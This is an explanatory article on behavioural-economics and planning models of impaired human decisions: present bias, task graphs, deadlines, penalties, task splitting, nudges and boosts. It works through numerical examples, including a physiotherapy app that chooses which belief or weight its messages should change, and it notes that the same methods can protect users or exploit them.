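# How an AI assistant can correct a person's impaired decisions, and when that becomes manipulation

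## Background: two planners, one of them impaired

A person with an injured shoulder wants to regain full use of it. A physician has recommended daily exercises, and the person agrees that they are worth doing but skips them on many days. An app on the person's phone serves the same goal and can send one message a day.

Computer scientists and behavioural economists model situations like this as two planners working on one problem. The user is the person making the decisions, here whether to exercise today. The assistant is the system that tries to influence them, here the app. Because the assistant cannot do the exercises itself, it can only change something about how the user decides, so it needs a model of the user's decision-making, including its faults. An impairment is any such fault that keeps users from a goal they hold themselves.

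### The shoulder as a Markov decision process

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2023) uses one to model an app user exercising to heal a shoulder. The states are levels of recovery from 1 to N, where N is a healed shoulder, plus a disengaged state in which the user has stopped exercising for good or deleted the app. The two actions are exercising and skipping. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to a particular next state. Exercising raises recovery by one level with some probability, while skipping leaves it unchanged and carries a risk of disengagement. Rewards measure how good or bad an outcome feels to the user, such as +10 for a healed shoulder and −1 for the burden of a session. The discount factor γ is a number from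 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. To find the best one, a planner computes the value of each action, meaning the discounted rewards to expect from taking it now and choosing well afterwards. The Bellman equation defines this value by recursion:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. T is the probability of reaching s′ by taking action a in state s, R is the reward for that transition, and the last term is the value of the best action a′ available in s′.

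The value of γ can decide whether a user keeps exercising. Suppose that two users have the same shoulder problem, routine and wish to recover, but one has γ = 0.9 and the other has γ = 0.1. Every session succeeds, and giving up is worth 0. One session from the goal, exercising is worth −1 + 10 = 9 to both. For the user with γ = 0.9, it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 two sessions from the goal and 5.39 three sessions from it, so this user exercises until reaching the goal. For the user with γ = 0.1, it is worth −1 + 0.1 × 9 = −0.1 two sessions from the goal, which is worse than giving up.

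Numbers like γ are decision parameters, part of the user's own model of the problem, and they can be wrong. Shin and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks a session has a 0.1 chance of strengthening the joint when the real chance is 0.7. Such a user may plan flawlessly from that estimate and still end up with a bad plan because the estimate is wrong. The app has its own MDP, in which the actions are messages, the reward is +1 on days when the user exercises and −1 on days when they don't, and the joint improves with the real probability.

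### Why some plans reverse themselves

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor for each step of delay. Economists usually write this factor as δ. If δ is 0.9 per day, rewards delayed by zero, one, two and three days have weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds a second number, β, for present bias. An immediate reward has weight 1, and a reward t days away has weight βδᵗ. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the weights for today and the next three days are 1, 0.45, 0.41 and 0.36. The steepest drop is between today and tomorrow because β reduces all delayed rewards by the same factor but leaves immediate ones unchanged.

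In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) separate the two forms with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that virtually everyone asked in February would pick the seven hours, but that when April 1 arrives, most people are apt to put the work off.

Exponential discounting cannot produce that switch. With a daily δ of 0.995, the eight hours two weeks away weigh as much on April 1 as 7.46 hours now, so the person does the seven. On February 1 both jobs weigh less, 5.21 against 5.55, but their ratio is unchanged and so is the choice. A more impatient person with δ = 0.99 would postpone on April 1, at 6.95 against 7, and would already have planned to postpone in February. With δ = 1 and β = 0.5, the person does switch. In February both jobs lie in the future and count half, 3.5 against 4, so the plan is to work on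 April 1. On the day itself the seven hours count in full and the eight still count as 4, so the person postpones, although the jobs themselves have not changed.

β is a convenient simplification of a smoother curve, hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away might keep 1/(1 + d) of its weight. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, illustrate it with money. On that curve $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today and loses to $100 now. Push both sums 30 days further off and they are worth $3.44 and $3.23, so the larger one wins, until the thirtieth day comes.

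### Naive and sophisticated users

A present-biased user's choices also depend on how they expect to behave later. A naive user believes they will stick to today's plan tomorrow, while a sophisticated user knows they won't and plans around it.

O'Donoghue and Rabin work through a case with four Saturdays. Someone must spend one of them writing a report and miss that night's film. The films get better each week, and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the person. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever it is done. A person with β = 1 writes it on the first Saturday. A naive person with β = 0.5 compares losing 3 now with losing half of 5, or 2.5, next week, and puts the report off. They do the same on the second Saturday, comparing 5 with 4, and on the third, comparing 8 with 6.5, so they write it on the last Saturday and miss the film worth 13.

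A sophisticated person with the same β reasons backwards. They know they would give in on the third Saturday, since 8 is more than 6.5. Waiting on the second Saturday therefore means waiting until the fourth, which feels like a loss of 6.5. That is more than 5, so they will write the report on the second. Knowing this, they can see the first film.

Foreseeing one's own present bias does not always help. Take a person with a single free ticket to one of four films, shown on successive Saturdays, where the pleasure of the film is immediate. A person without present bias waits for the best film. A naive person, who has the bias but doesn't foresee it, gives in a week early. A sophisticated person, who does foresee it, goes to the worst film on the first Saturday because they expect to give in later anyway and see no point in holding out. An assistant that only told users about their own bias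 could therefore make some of them worse off.

Real people seem to be a mixture of sophisticated and naive. O'Donoghue and Rabin point to Christmas savings clubs and alcohol clinics as signs of sophistication, since only someone who distrusts their future self would pay to have fewer choices. They also note that people keep expecting to have willpower tomorrow that they lacked today. A sincere promise from the therapy app's user to exercise tomorrow is therefore weak evidence that they will.

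### Six impairments, and what an assistant can change

Present bias is one of several faults that can produce the same skipped session.

| Impairment | What goes wrong | What an assistant can change |
|---|---|---|
| Too low a discount factor | Distant rewards hardly count | How strongly the later consequence figures in today's choice |
| Present bias | The user makes a good plan and then breaks it | The options on offer, the size of the steps, the timing of rewards |
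| Misjudged odds | Effort seems less (or more) likely to succeed than it is | The evidence of progress that the user sees |
| Excessive felt burden | The helpful act feels too costly to begin | The effort of starting, or the enjoyment |
| Forgetting | The user acts on an outdated picture of the situation | Reminders, or direct advice on what to do next |
| Planning too few steps ahead | Consequences lie beyond the point where planning stops | The cost of looking further, points for good moves, training |

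A low discount factor and present bias are easy to confuse, but they call for different help. The user with a very low γ never planned to exercise and doesn't change their mind, while the present-biased user did plan to and may be glad to lose the chance to back out. Kleinberg and Oren (2014) point out in *Time-Inconsistent Planning* that taking options away can help a person with present bias, but never a person whose preferences are consistent over time.

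Forgetting and short planning are limits on thinking that no single weight or probability captures. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models a person navigating a space while their memory decays. The person acts as well as possible given their beliefs, but those beliefs have drifted from the facts, and the errors accumulate from step to step. Someone who plans only a step ahead may care about the future as much as anyone, so giving the future more weight does little for them if they never work out the relevant consequence.

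Felt burden is the most debatable entry. Pain is a reason to skip a session, and anyone who calls the burden excessive is already judging how much pain the goal is worth.

### Allowing for a bias, working around it, acting on it

Much of the research aims only to infer what users want despite their biases, not to correct those biases. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day but wants to quit. A system that takes choices at face value would infer that this person likes smoking. Their program infers preferences and biases together. In one case, a person goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The program assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, because the routes suggest that the person set out for the café and gave in to temptation when passing the doughnut shop. A program that doesn't account for present bias infers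 that the person prefers doughnuts.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to training chatbots on human judgments of their answers. A language model estimates how likely each judgment is to reflect a known bias, and suspect judgments get less weight. In tests that by default used three biased judgments for every sound one, the resulting chatbot chose the unbiased answer more often than one trained without the correction.

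Such methods can learn only so much by watching. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *From Observation to Intervention* for a person who learns from experience but misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate. Suppose exercise works 70% of the time and the user notices only half of the successes. That user will behave exactly like an unbiased person with the same starting beliefs for whom exercise works 35% of the time, so no amount of data on their actions alone will distinguish the two. For confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe, Biechy and colleagues show that forcing a run of failures and seeing who keeps going can work as a test. In a therapy app, that would mean deliberately spoiling sessions, and few patients would want that. Whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias remains an open question.

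Other systems work around the fault. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags with controls that are hard to master. Their system learned each player's mistaken idea of what the controls do, used it to infer where the player was trying to go, and then issued the command that would take the craft there. The craft flies better without the player having to correct that mistaken idea.

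*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models an assistant that accommodates a user's limited attention. The assistant proposes edits to a design or a piece of code, and the user accepts or rejects them. The user is more likely to accept an edit than reject it only when the gain in value exceeds a penalty that grows with the size of the change. For example, if the gain equals the size of the change and the penalty is half the square of the size, the two are equal at size 2. The user will probably reject any larger change, even though it would add more value. In simulations, the assistant does better when it takes account of what the user can evaluate, but it doesn't improve the user's ability to evaluate.

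An assistant corrects an impaired decision by changing the impairment itself. It might lead a user who neglects the future to give it more weight, or lead one who underrates the exercises to believe they are more likely to help. Shin and colleagues contrast this with earlier work, which they say let the assistant function despite the user's impairments but left those impairments unchanged. Of the three approaches, this is the most ambitious and the most intrusive, because the assistant sets out to change how a person decides.

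### Nudges and boosts

One common way to correct people's decisions is the nudge, a term that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in a 2008 book. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) quotes their definition of a nudge as a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably alters behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives", and that is easy and cheap to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) cites the example of automatic enrolment in US retirement plans, which raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%. The evidence for defaults like this is solid, but the evidence for nudges in general is weaker. *Boosting* cites a meta-analysis that found no evidence of an effect after correcting for journals'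 tendency to publish positive results.

A boost teaches a skill. In Herzog and Hertwig's example, a doctor must judge whether a feverish patient has sepsis. Ten percent of the clinic's walk-in patients have it, and the symptoms appear in 80% of those patients and 10% of the rest. Most people find the answer hard to see in percentages but easy to see in counts. Out of 100 patients, 8 with sepsis and 9 without it show the symptoms, so the chance that a patient with symptoms has sepsis is 8 in 17, or 47%. Presenting the figures as counts once is a short-term boost. Training the doctor to convert them unaided is a long-term boost, which is what the word usually means.

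The usual way to tell a nudge from a boost is to remove the intervention. Nudged behaviour should revert, while a learned skill should stay. The test is imperfect. Congiu and Moscati (2022), in *A review of nudges*, describe signs encouraging people to take the stairs whose effect outlasted the signs for a time. They also note that a "look right" sign on a London street fits both definitions. In the shoulder example, a message that makes recovery count for more in today's decision but wears off by tomorrow is a nudge. Teaching the user to save a favourite audiobook for the exercises is a boost, since it lowers the burden even on days when the app sends no message. Many useful interventions are neither, such as removing an option, paying a reward or telling a chess player which move to make.

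A boost needs the user's attention and cooperation, so the user can refuse it, while a nudge can work unnoticed. Thaler and Sunstein's wording also doesn't specify who must benefit from a nudge. Congiu and Moscati give the example of a magazine that sells online access for $59 and print with online access for $125. Adding a print-only offer, also at $125, leads more people to buy the bundle. This benefits the seller, although the added offer forbids no options and changes no prices.

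## A procrastinator on a graph of tasks: removing options, splitting tasks and placing rewards

An assistant that cannot make a user less present-biased can still change the user's tasks by setting a deadline, splitting a job into smaller pieces or rewarding progress along the way. Most research on these remedies uses Kleinberg and Oren's model, which represents a project as a graph. Each node is a state of partial progress, and each arrow between nodes is a task that takes some amount of effort, such as hours of work. No sequence of arrows leads back to an earlier state.

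The user starts at node s and wants to reach node t, the finished project. At every node they compare all remaining routes, counting the next task at its full cost and every later task at β times its cost. They do the first task on the route with the lowest weighted total, then compare again from the new node. To isolate present bias, Kleinberg and Oren leave out ordinary discounting and assume a naive user.

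### One project, three routes

Their first example has β = 1/2 and three ways to finish.

| Route | Task costs, in order | Real total | How it looks from s |
|---|---|---|---|
| s–a–b–t | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| s–c–d–t | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| s–c–e–t | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The user sets off for c, intending to go on to d. At c, however, continuing through d looks like 8 + 4 = 12 and continuing through e looks like 2 + 8 = 10, so the user turns towards e. This route has a total of 26, the highest of the three, when 20 was possible.

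Deleting the task from c to e keeps the user on the original plan, at a total cost of 24. Deleting node c lowers the cost to 20. The user's change of mind at c is the easier mistake to notice, but they had already chosen a worse path than necessary at s.

### Starting and then quitting

To model quitting, Kleinberg and Oren place a reward r at t and let the user stop at any node. The user stops when even the best remaining route seems to require more effort than βr. The user multiplies the reward by β even when it comes right after the current task.

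A user with β = 1/2 must do two tasks in a row, which take 1 and 4 units of effort, to get a reward of 7. At the start, the user halves both the second task's effort and the reward, so the project seems to take 1 + 2 = 3 units for a reward of 3.5, and the user begins. At the second task, the effort is the full 4 but the reward still feels like 3.5, so the user quits and gets nothing for the first task. Someone without the bias would finish, because the reward of 7 exceeds the total effort of 5.

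Raising the reward to 8 solves the problem, because it then feels like 4, which equals the cost of the second task, and the user continues when the two are equal. Splitting the second task into two tasks of cost 2 also works, without raising the reward. The remaining work then feels like 3 at the start, 3 after the first task and 2 before the last, so it never exceeds the 3.5 that the original reward feels like.

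Deadlines fit the same model. Kleinberg and Oren describe a three-week course with two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. The reward for passing is 16, which feels like 8 when β = 1/2. In the first week, the plan that seems easiest is to wait and then do one project in each remaining week. In the second week, that plan seems to take 4 + 2 = 6 units, while leaving both projects to the end seems to take 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so the student waits again. In the third week, the two projects take 9 units, which is more than the perceived reward of 8, so the student drops out.

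If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, the state "two weeks gone, nothing done" disappears from the graph. The student then does one project in each of the last two weeks, as they had planned from the beginning.

### How much a procrastinator can waste

Suppose a job takes 1 unit of effort today, the effort grows by 50% with each day of delay, and waiting takes no effort. A user with β = 1/2 always prefers to do the job tomorrow, because they count tomorrow's 1.5 units as only 0.75. They therefore wait until the last possible day. After ten days the job takes about 58 times the original effort, and after twenty days more than 3,000 times.

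Kleinberg and Oren prove that if the ratio of the user's effort to the least possible effort grows exponentially with the number of nodes, the graph must contain a large "fan", a chain of states that each have their own way to the goal, so that the user can put off the same job again and again. Albers and Kraft (2016), in *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents*, report a sharper limit from *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014), which is that without a fan of k states, the ratio is at most (1/β)^(k−2). With β = 1/2 and no fan of four states, the user spends at most four times the least possible effort. An assistant trying to detect dangerous procrastination should therefore look for long chains of states in which the user can still leave the job until tomorrow.

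Procrastination does less harm in some kinds of work. *Present-Biased Optimization* (Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach, 2021) considers a reader who wants to learn a set of concepts from books that each cover some of them. The reader repeatedly plans a full reading list and starts with its easiest book. A reader who ends up reading k books puts in at most k times the necessary effort, because the original best list, minus any books already read, always remains available, so no book the reader chooses takes more effort than that whole list.

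### Options the user needs but never takes

An assistant that removes every option except a single good route can stop the user from starting at all. Fomin and Strømme (2019) give the example of Bob in *Time-Inconsistent Planning: Simple Motivation Is Hard to Find*. Bob is considering a five-day course worth 59 to him, and his β is 1/3. Tripling every number avoids fractions without changing his choices, so today's work counts three times while later work and the reward count once.

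Working evenly would take Bob 6, 10, 10, 10 and 10 units of effort over the five days. He counts the current day's effort triple, so at the start this looks like 18 + 40 = 58, and he enrols. On the second day, the even schedule looks like 30 + 30 = 60, which is too much. He switches to a schedule with a lighter second day, which takes 6, 10, 16 and 10 from there and looks like 18 + 36 = 54. On the third day he eases off again, switching to a schedule that leaves 21 for the final day. When that day comes, the 21 counts as 63, and he quits.

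The assistant has to remove the last of these schedules and keep the other two. Bob will then finish on the second one. He needs the even schedule to begin, although he will not follow it, because the second schedule alone would have looked like 18 + 42 = 60 at the start and he would never have enrolled.

Kleinberg and Oren, who first described this effect, acknowledge that a designer could use it to deceive people. They also suggest a kinder case, in which someone takes up the violin expecting to play professionally in concerts, finds the serious training too demanding, and still gets value from playing. They prove that few such unused options are needed. Once an assistant has removed everything unnecessary, each node has at most one outgoing task off the user's actual route.

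### Rewards, penalties and smaller steps

Three other instruments would also put the user in the first example on the cheapest route, the one through a.

| Change | Route through a, seen from s | Route through c, seen from s | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward of 5 for reaching a | 15.5 | 16 | The assistant pays 5 |
| A penalty of 3 for going from s to c | 18 | 19 | Nobody, since the user avoids c |
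| Splitting the first task towards a into two halves of 8 | 14 | 16 | Nobody |

Somebody has to pay for rewards, and they may also do little to reduce delay. Albers and Kraft imagine Alice, whose family offers her 1 euro to wash the car. The car gets dirtier, so the effort of washing it, measured in euros, is i/50 on day i. With β = 1/3 she always prefers to do it tomorrow, and on day 50 she gives up. With a deadline on day 16 she would wash the car, because the effort would then be 0.32 and the euro would feel like 0.33. A larger reward for the finished job would not make her start sooner. If the offer stands for 100 days, she waits until the last day, when the effort is 2 and the family must pay 6 euros to get the car washed.

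Rewards can also be used to exploit Alice. Suppose the effort of washing the car feels to her like losing 1 euro, the effort of cleaning her room afterwards feels like losing 6, and her family promises 10 euros for doing both. At the start, the later net gain of 4 euros feels like 1.33, which outweighs the effort of washing the car, so she washes it. When she gets to the room, the 10 euros feel like only 3.33, which is less than the 6 euros of effort, so she stops. The family gets a clean car without paying, whereas a reward for the car alone would have had to be 3 euros. Kleinberg and Oren had anticipated such schemes and suggested a version of the problem that allows only rewards the user will actually collect.

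Penalties are more flexible than deletion. Albers and Kraft (2017), in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, point out that a large enough penalty rules an option out, so penalties can do whatever deletion can. A small penalty can also deter the user from taking a shortcut today while leaving the plan to take it tomorrow attractive, and that plan may be what keeps the user working. This is possible because the user counts a penalty in full when about to incur it, but at only β times its size when it lies in the future. In the best case, penalties reduce the reward needed by a factor of almost 1/β compared with deletion. Albers and Kraft also show how to attach penalties to every exit from a chosen route so that a user who believes the threat stays on the route and never incurs one.

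Splitting a task removes no options and involves no threats, but the sizes of the steps affect how many people finish. Kleinberg and Oren consider a population whose β values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a task costs c and the reward is r, the share who finish under the best division into k steps is (1 − c/r)^(1/k). For a cost of 12 and a reward of 16, that is 25% with one step and 50% with two. In the best two-step division, the first step costs 4 and the second costs 8, and everyone who completes the first also completes the second. With two equal steps of 6, only 40% would finish, because the first step would put more people off.

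*Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents* (Halpern and Saraf, 2023) studies splitting tasks in whole graphs, where the user can still change route after each piece. The intended use is an app that suggests smaller steps for a to-do list but cannot enforce them. For tasks on the route that takes the least effort, the best pieces again start small and grow. With β = 1/2, three pieces should contain 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 of the work. The user then behaves as if the current task took 8/7 of its real effort relative to later ones, instead of twice as much. If the number of pieces per task grows in proportion to the number of nodes, the worst possible waste of effort falls from exponential to a constant factor.

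These results assume that work can be divided at any point and that restarting after a break takes no extra effort. Real tasks are harder to divide and resume, and an app that split everything into dozens of pieces would soon become a burden.

### Getting particular tasks done

Sometimes somebody wants the user to complete certain tasks on the way to the goal. *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024) describes a PhD student with β = 1/3 whose degree is worth 24, which feels like 8. After a first project costing 6, there are three ways to finish. The first has tasks costing 2, 2 and 2. The second has tasks costing 1 and 6. The third starts with the same task of cost 1, followed by tasks costing 3 and 7. The student plans to take the first way, switches to the second and then to the third, and finishes at a total cost of 17 instead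 of 12.

The supervisor cares most about the project at the end of the second route, which takes 6 units of effort. Offering only that route would fail, because its total effort looks like 8⅓ at the start and the student would leave. Deleting the turn-off to the third route is enough. The first route still looks like exactly 8, so the student begins, switches to the second route after the first project and finishes that route.

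A supervisor can also add tasks. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an engineer with β = 1/2 who is building an AI tool and whose manager wants a critical evaluation step done. Without intervention, the engineer takes a shortcut that skips the evaluation, at a total cost of 22. When the manager removes the shortcut, the engineer prefers another route without the evaluation, at a total cost of 26. The manager then adds a link from the middle of that route to the evaluation. The engineer starts on the same route, finds the new link attractive on reaching it, and completes the evaluation at a total cost of 31.

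The manager may have good reasons, since the evaluation affects the tool's reliability and whether it meets regulations. But the engineer works harder than on either of the routes they would have chosen, and the method succeeds because they don't foresee that they will change their mind. The same calculation can be used to protect users from their present bias or to exploit that bias for someone else's purposes.

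### How hard it is to find the best intervention

A computer can easily check a proposed intervention by simulating where the user ends up, but finding the best intervention is much harder. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* and Albers and Kraft independently showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether some set of deletions will get the user to the goal for a given reward. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

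Fast methods can get closer to the best answer for some instruments than for others. If that common belief is right, no fast method for choosing penalties can guarantee a required reward below about 1.08 times the smallest possible, but Albers and Kraft have one that guarantees at most twice the smallest. For deletions, the best known guarantee is a factor of 1 + √n, where n is the number of nodes, and no fast method can guarantee a factor below √n/3. For rewards along the way, fast methods cannot guarantee any finite factor. This is a practical argument for penalties, although these results don't show whether users would accept them.

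Fomin and Strømme give a fast method for finding the best single route to leave open. The problem becomes NP-hard again if the plan may leave the user a choice at even one node, but their proof relies on enormous differences between task costs. With moderate whole-number costs and few choices, the problem is manageable.

An assistant that makes only a few changes can try every combination of them. With 100 tasks and at most three deletions, a computer can easily simulate all of the roughly 167,000 combinations. With ten deletions, there are more than 17 trillion. Belova and colleagues show that this growth is probably unavoidable in general, even when only one task is compulsory.

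Their 2026 paper covers both adding and deleting tasks, and shows more precisely when the problem becomes hard. It uses treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from a tree, where routes branch but never rejoin. At treewidth 1 there is only one route to the goal and nothing to optimise. At treewidth 2, where routes can split and rejoin in simple ways, finding the smallest set of changes is already NP-hard. Belova and colleagues give a method that works well when the treewidth is small and the possible routes to the goal add up to only a few different amounts of effort. Rounding the effort for each task reduces the number of different totals. If no route has more than ten tasks and each takes a whole number of hours up to five, there are at most 51. More precise estimates of effort could therefore make an assistant's job harder without making its advice much better.

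### Users who know their bias

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies sophisticated users, who foresee their own choices, on the same graphs. Because of this foresight, they never start a project and then quit. When they must reach the goal, their total effort is at most 1/β times the minimum, or double when β = 1/2, however large the graph.

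An intervention that helps a naive user can hurt a sophisticated one. Suppose that a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and that β = 1/2, so future effort feels half as large as it is. A naive user puts the report off twice and does it on Saturday, with 2.25 units of effort. A sophisticated user knows on Thursday that they would put it off again on Friday, so waiting would mean 2.25 units on Saturday. That feels like 1.125, which is more than 1, so they write the report on Thursday. If the deadline moves to Friday, the naive user writes the report that day, and their effort falls from 2.25 to 1.5. The sophisticated user now waits until Friday too, because on Thursday the 1.5 units feel like only 0.75, and their effort rises from 1 to 1.5.

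Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a larger reward can also make a sophisticated user refuse a project they would accept for a smaller one. For example, a first task might take 6 units of effort, after which the user can either finish at once for another 6 or wait without effort and finish later for 10. Again β = 1/2. With a reward of 19, the user knows they would not finish after waiting, since the last step would take 10 and the reward would feel like 9.5. They would therefore finish at once, so the whole project feels like 6 + 3 = 9 at the start, and they accept. With a reward of 20, they would finish even after waiting, so after the first task they would be tempted to wait, because 10 later feels like 5. At the start, the project then feels like 6 + 5 = 11 against a reward that feels like 10, and they refuse.

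Among users who partly understand their bias, those who overestimate it spend at most the minimum effort times the bias factor they wrongly expect, but those who underestimate it can waste as much effort as naive users. Sophisticated users also lose their advantage when the project consists of pleasures to collect instead of work to do. A naive user then gets at least a share β of the best possible total, while a sophisticated one can get only a tiny fraction of it, for the same reason that the film-goer with one free ticket used it on the worst film.

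### When the assistant does not know β

An assistant will rarely know a user's β exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. Kleinberg and Oren show that as β varies between 0 and 1, users take at most as many different routes through a graph as the graph has tasks. Whole ranges of β therefore lead to the same behaviour, though near the edge of a range a tiny difference in β can change that behaviour a great deal.

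*The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) illustrates this with two runners who have two weeks to train for a race. Workout A takes 1 unit of effort each week, while workout B takes 3 in the first week and 9 in the second. The race then takes 13 units after two weeks of A, 1 after two weeks of B and 16 after a mixture. Finishing is worth 27. Alice has a β of 0.49, and Bob, who is slightly less biased, has a β of 0.51. Alice chooses A both times and finishes the race. Bob starts with B because doing B both weeks looks slightly better to him. In the second week, continuing with B looks like 9.51 units of effort and switching to A looks like 9.16, so he switches. The race now takes 16 units of effort and the reward feels like only 13.77, so he gives up.

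A penalty of 0.5 for switching from B to A keeps Bob on his original programme and makes no difference to Alice. Albers and Kraft prove that one set of penalties can always work for every β in a given range, with at most twice the reward needed when penalties are designed for a single known β. If a user's β changes unpredictably from one step to the next, this limit rises from twice the reward to 1 plus the ratio of the highest β to the lowest. For a user who varies between 0.4 and 0.8, the reward might have to be up to three times as large.

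## A physical therapy app: which belief or weight should it change?

Deadlines, penalties and smaller steps change the user's tasks but not how the user decides. A therapy app can do little of this, because it cannot make a shoulder heal faster or fine anyone for skipping a session. It can send messages, but these can only work by changing what the user expects or how much the user cares about it. Shin and colleagues use their model of the injured shoulder to work out which belief or weight a message should change, for which user and at what point in the recovery.

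A 2025 survey of experts, *Determining the Prioritization of Behavior Change Techniques for Long-Term Stroke Rehabilitation*, cites estimates that 65% or 70% of physiotherapy patients follow their home exercises only in part or not at all. Known barriers include pain during exercise and low self-efficacy, which means that patients doubt they can do what the programme requires. Both have a rough counterpart in the model.

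### Five numbers and four kinds of message

Let k be the number of levels of recovery between the user and a healed shoulder. Five numbers describe how the user sees the situation.

| Number | What it stands for | Value in the examples below | A message that might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Burden of one session | −1 | A suggestion for making sessions more pleasant |
| G | Value of a healed shoulder | 10 | None |
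| D | Value of having given up | 0 | A warning about what quitting would cost |
| p | Believed chance that a session raises recovery by one level | Differs between users | A chart of the progress so far |
| γ | Discount factor | Differs between users | A reminder of the sport the user wants to play again |

The app can act on all of these except G. The reminder about sport is an example from *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same research group. A message affects only the user's decision that day, and the number returns to its old value by the next day.

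### When the user exercises

One step from the goal, a session costs B and, as the user sees it, has a chance p of bringing G. If it fails, the user faces the same choice a day later. The value of exercising is therefore

V(1) = B + pG + γ(1 − p)V(1)

Since V(1) appears on both sides, it has to be solved for. Writing z for 1 − γ(1 − p), the result is

V(1) = (pG + B)/z

From further away, a successful session brings no reward yet, only a position one step closer. The value at distance k then depends on the value at the distance below it:

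V(k) = (B + γpV(k−1))/z

The user compares this with the value of staying put. A user who never exercises eventually disengages, so when D is 0, staying put is worth 0 and the user exercises wherever V(k) is positive. Unlike the procrastinators on Kleinberg and Oren's graphs, users in this model never put off a worthwhile session until tomorrow, because they have a discount factor but no present bias, and they gain nothing by skipping a day.

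A short-sighted user with γ = 0.1 who correctly believes that a session succeeds 60% of the time has z = 0.96. One step from the goal, exercising is worth (6 − 1)/0.96 = 5.21. Two steps away, it is worth (−1 + 0.06 × 5.21)/0.96 = −0.72, so this user skips every session except those one step from the goal.

If a message raises γ to 1, the values become 8.33, 6.67, 5, 3.33 and 1.67 at one to five steps from the goal, and exactly 0 at six, so the user exercises from up to five steps away. Raising p to 1 instead gives the earlier example, in which every session succeeds but a user with γ = 0.1 still skips the session when two steps from the goal.

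An underconfident user shows the opposite pattern. Suppose γ is 0.6 and the user thinks a session has only a 10% chance of success. Even at the last step, the expected gain of 1 only equals the burden, so this user never exercises. Raising p to 1 gives values of 9, 4.4, 1.64 and −0.02, which is enough for three steps. Raising γ to 1 changes nothing, because the last step is still worth 0.

The reason for the difference becomes visible when the recursion is written out in full. With D = 0 and b for the size of the burden, the user exercises at distance k if

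pG · r^(k−1) > b · (1 + r + … + r^(k−1)), where r = γp/z

The factor r is the discount the user applies to the time it takes to succeed once. If γ = 1, waiting does not reduce a reward's value to the user, so r is 1 however many attempts a success may take. If p = 1, success takes exactly one session and r equals γ. More confidence therefore cannot raise r above γ, which is why encouragement does so little for the short-sighted user. At the last step, r drops out and the user compares only pG with b, so raising γ will not persuade a user who doubts that even the final session is worth the trouble.

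### Four users

The same calculation covers two more types of user, one who overestimates how well the exercises work and one who cares a great deal about the future. The real chance of success is 0.6 in all four cases. The last three columns give the greatest distance from the goal at which the user exercises.

| User | γ | p | Without a message | With γ raised to 1 | With p raised to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
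| Short-sighted | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 step | 5 steps | 1 step |
| Underconfident | 0.6 | 0.1 | Never | Never | 3 steps |
| Overconfident | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3 steps | 8 steps | 3 steps |
| Farsighted | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps |

An app designed to get as many sessions as possible should change γ for short-sighted and overconfident users, and p for underconfident and farsighted ones. Only the choices for short-sighted and underconfident users are obvious. The overconfident user is wrong about p, but the app leaves it alone because it is already so close to its maximum that raising it gains nothing. The app raises p for the farsighted user even though that user isn't wrong about it.

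### Two windows

Neither γ nor p can exceed 1. A user for whom both are 1 expects to need exactly k sessions and doesn't mind the wait, so they compare kB + G with D. (Shin and colleagues write k + 1 in place of k, which is one session more than the recursion gives.) With the values used here, the comparison is 10 − k against 0. When k is 10 or more, even the most persuasive message the model allows about the future or the chances of success can't get anyone to exercise.

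Changing the burden, B, or the value of having given up, D, has no such limit. If the app could make a session mildly enjoyable, B would turn positive and the user would exercise at any distance from the goal. Making the prospect of quitting bad enough has the same effect. Suppose that each skipped day carries a 20% risk of dropping out. To the short-sighted user, exercising every day with no goal in sight feels like a total value of about −1.1, while skipping until they drop out feels like about 0.22 times D. If D falls below about −5.1, the user will prefer to exercise, even though the healed shoulder has practically no influence on the decision.

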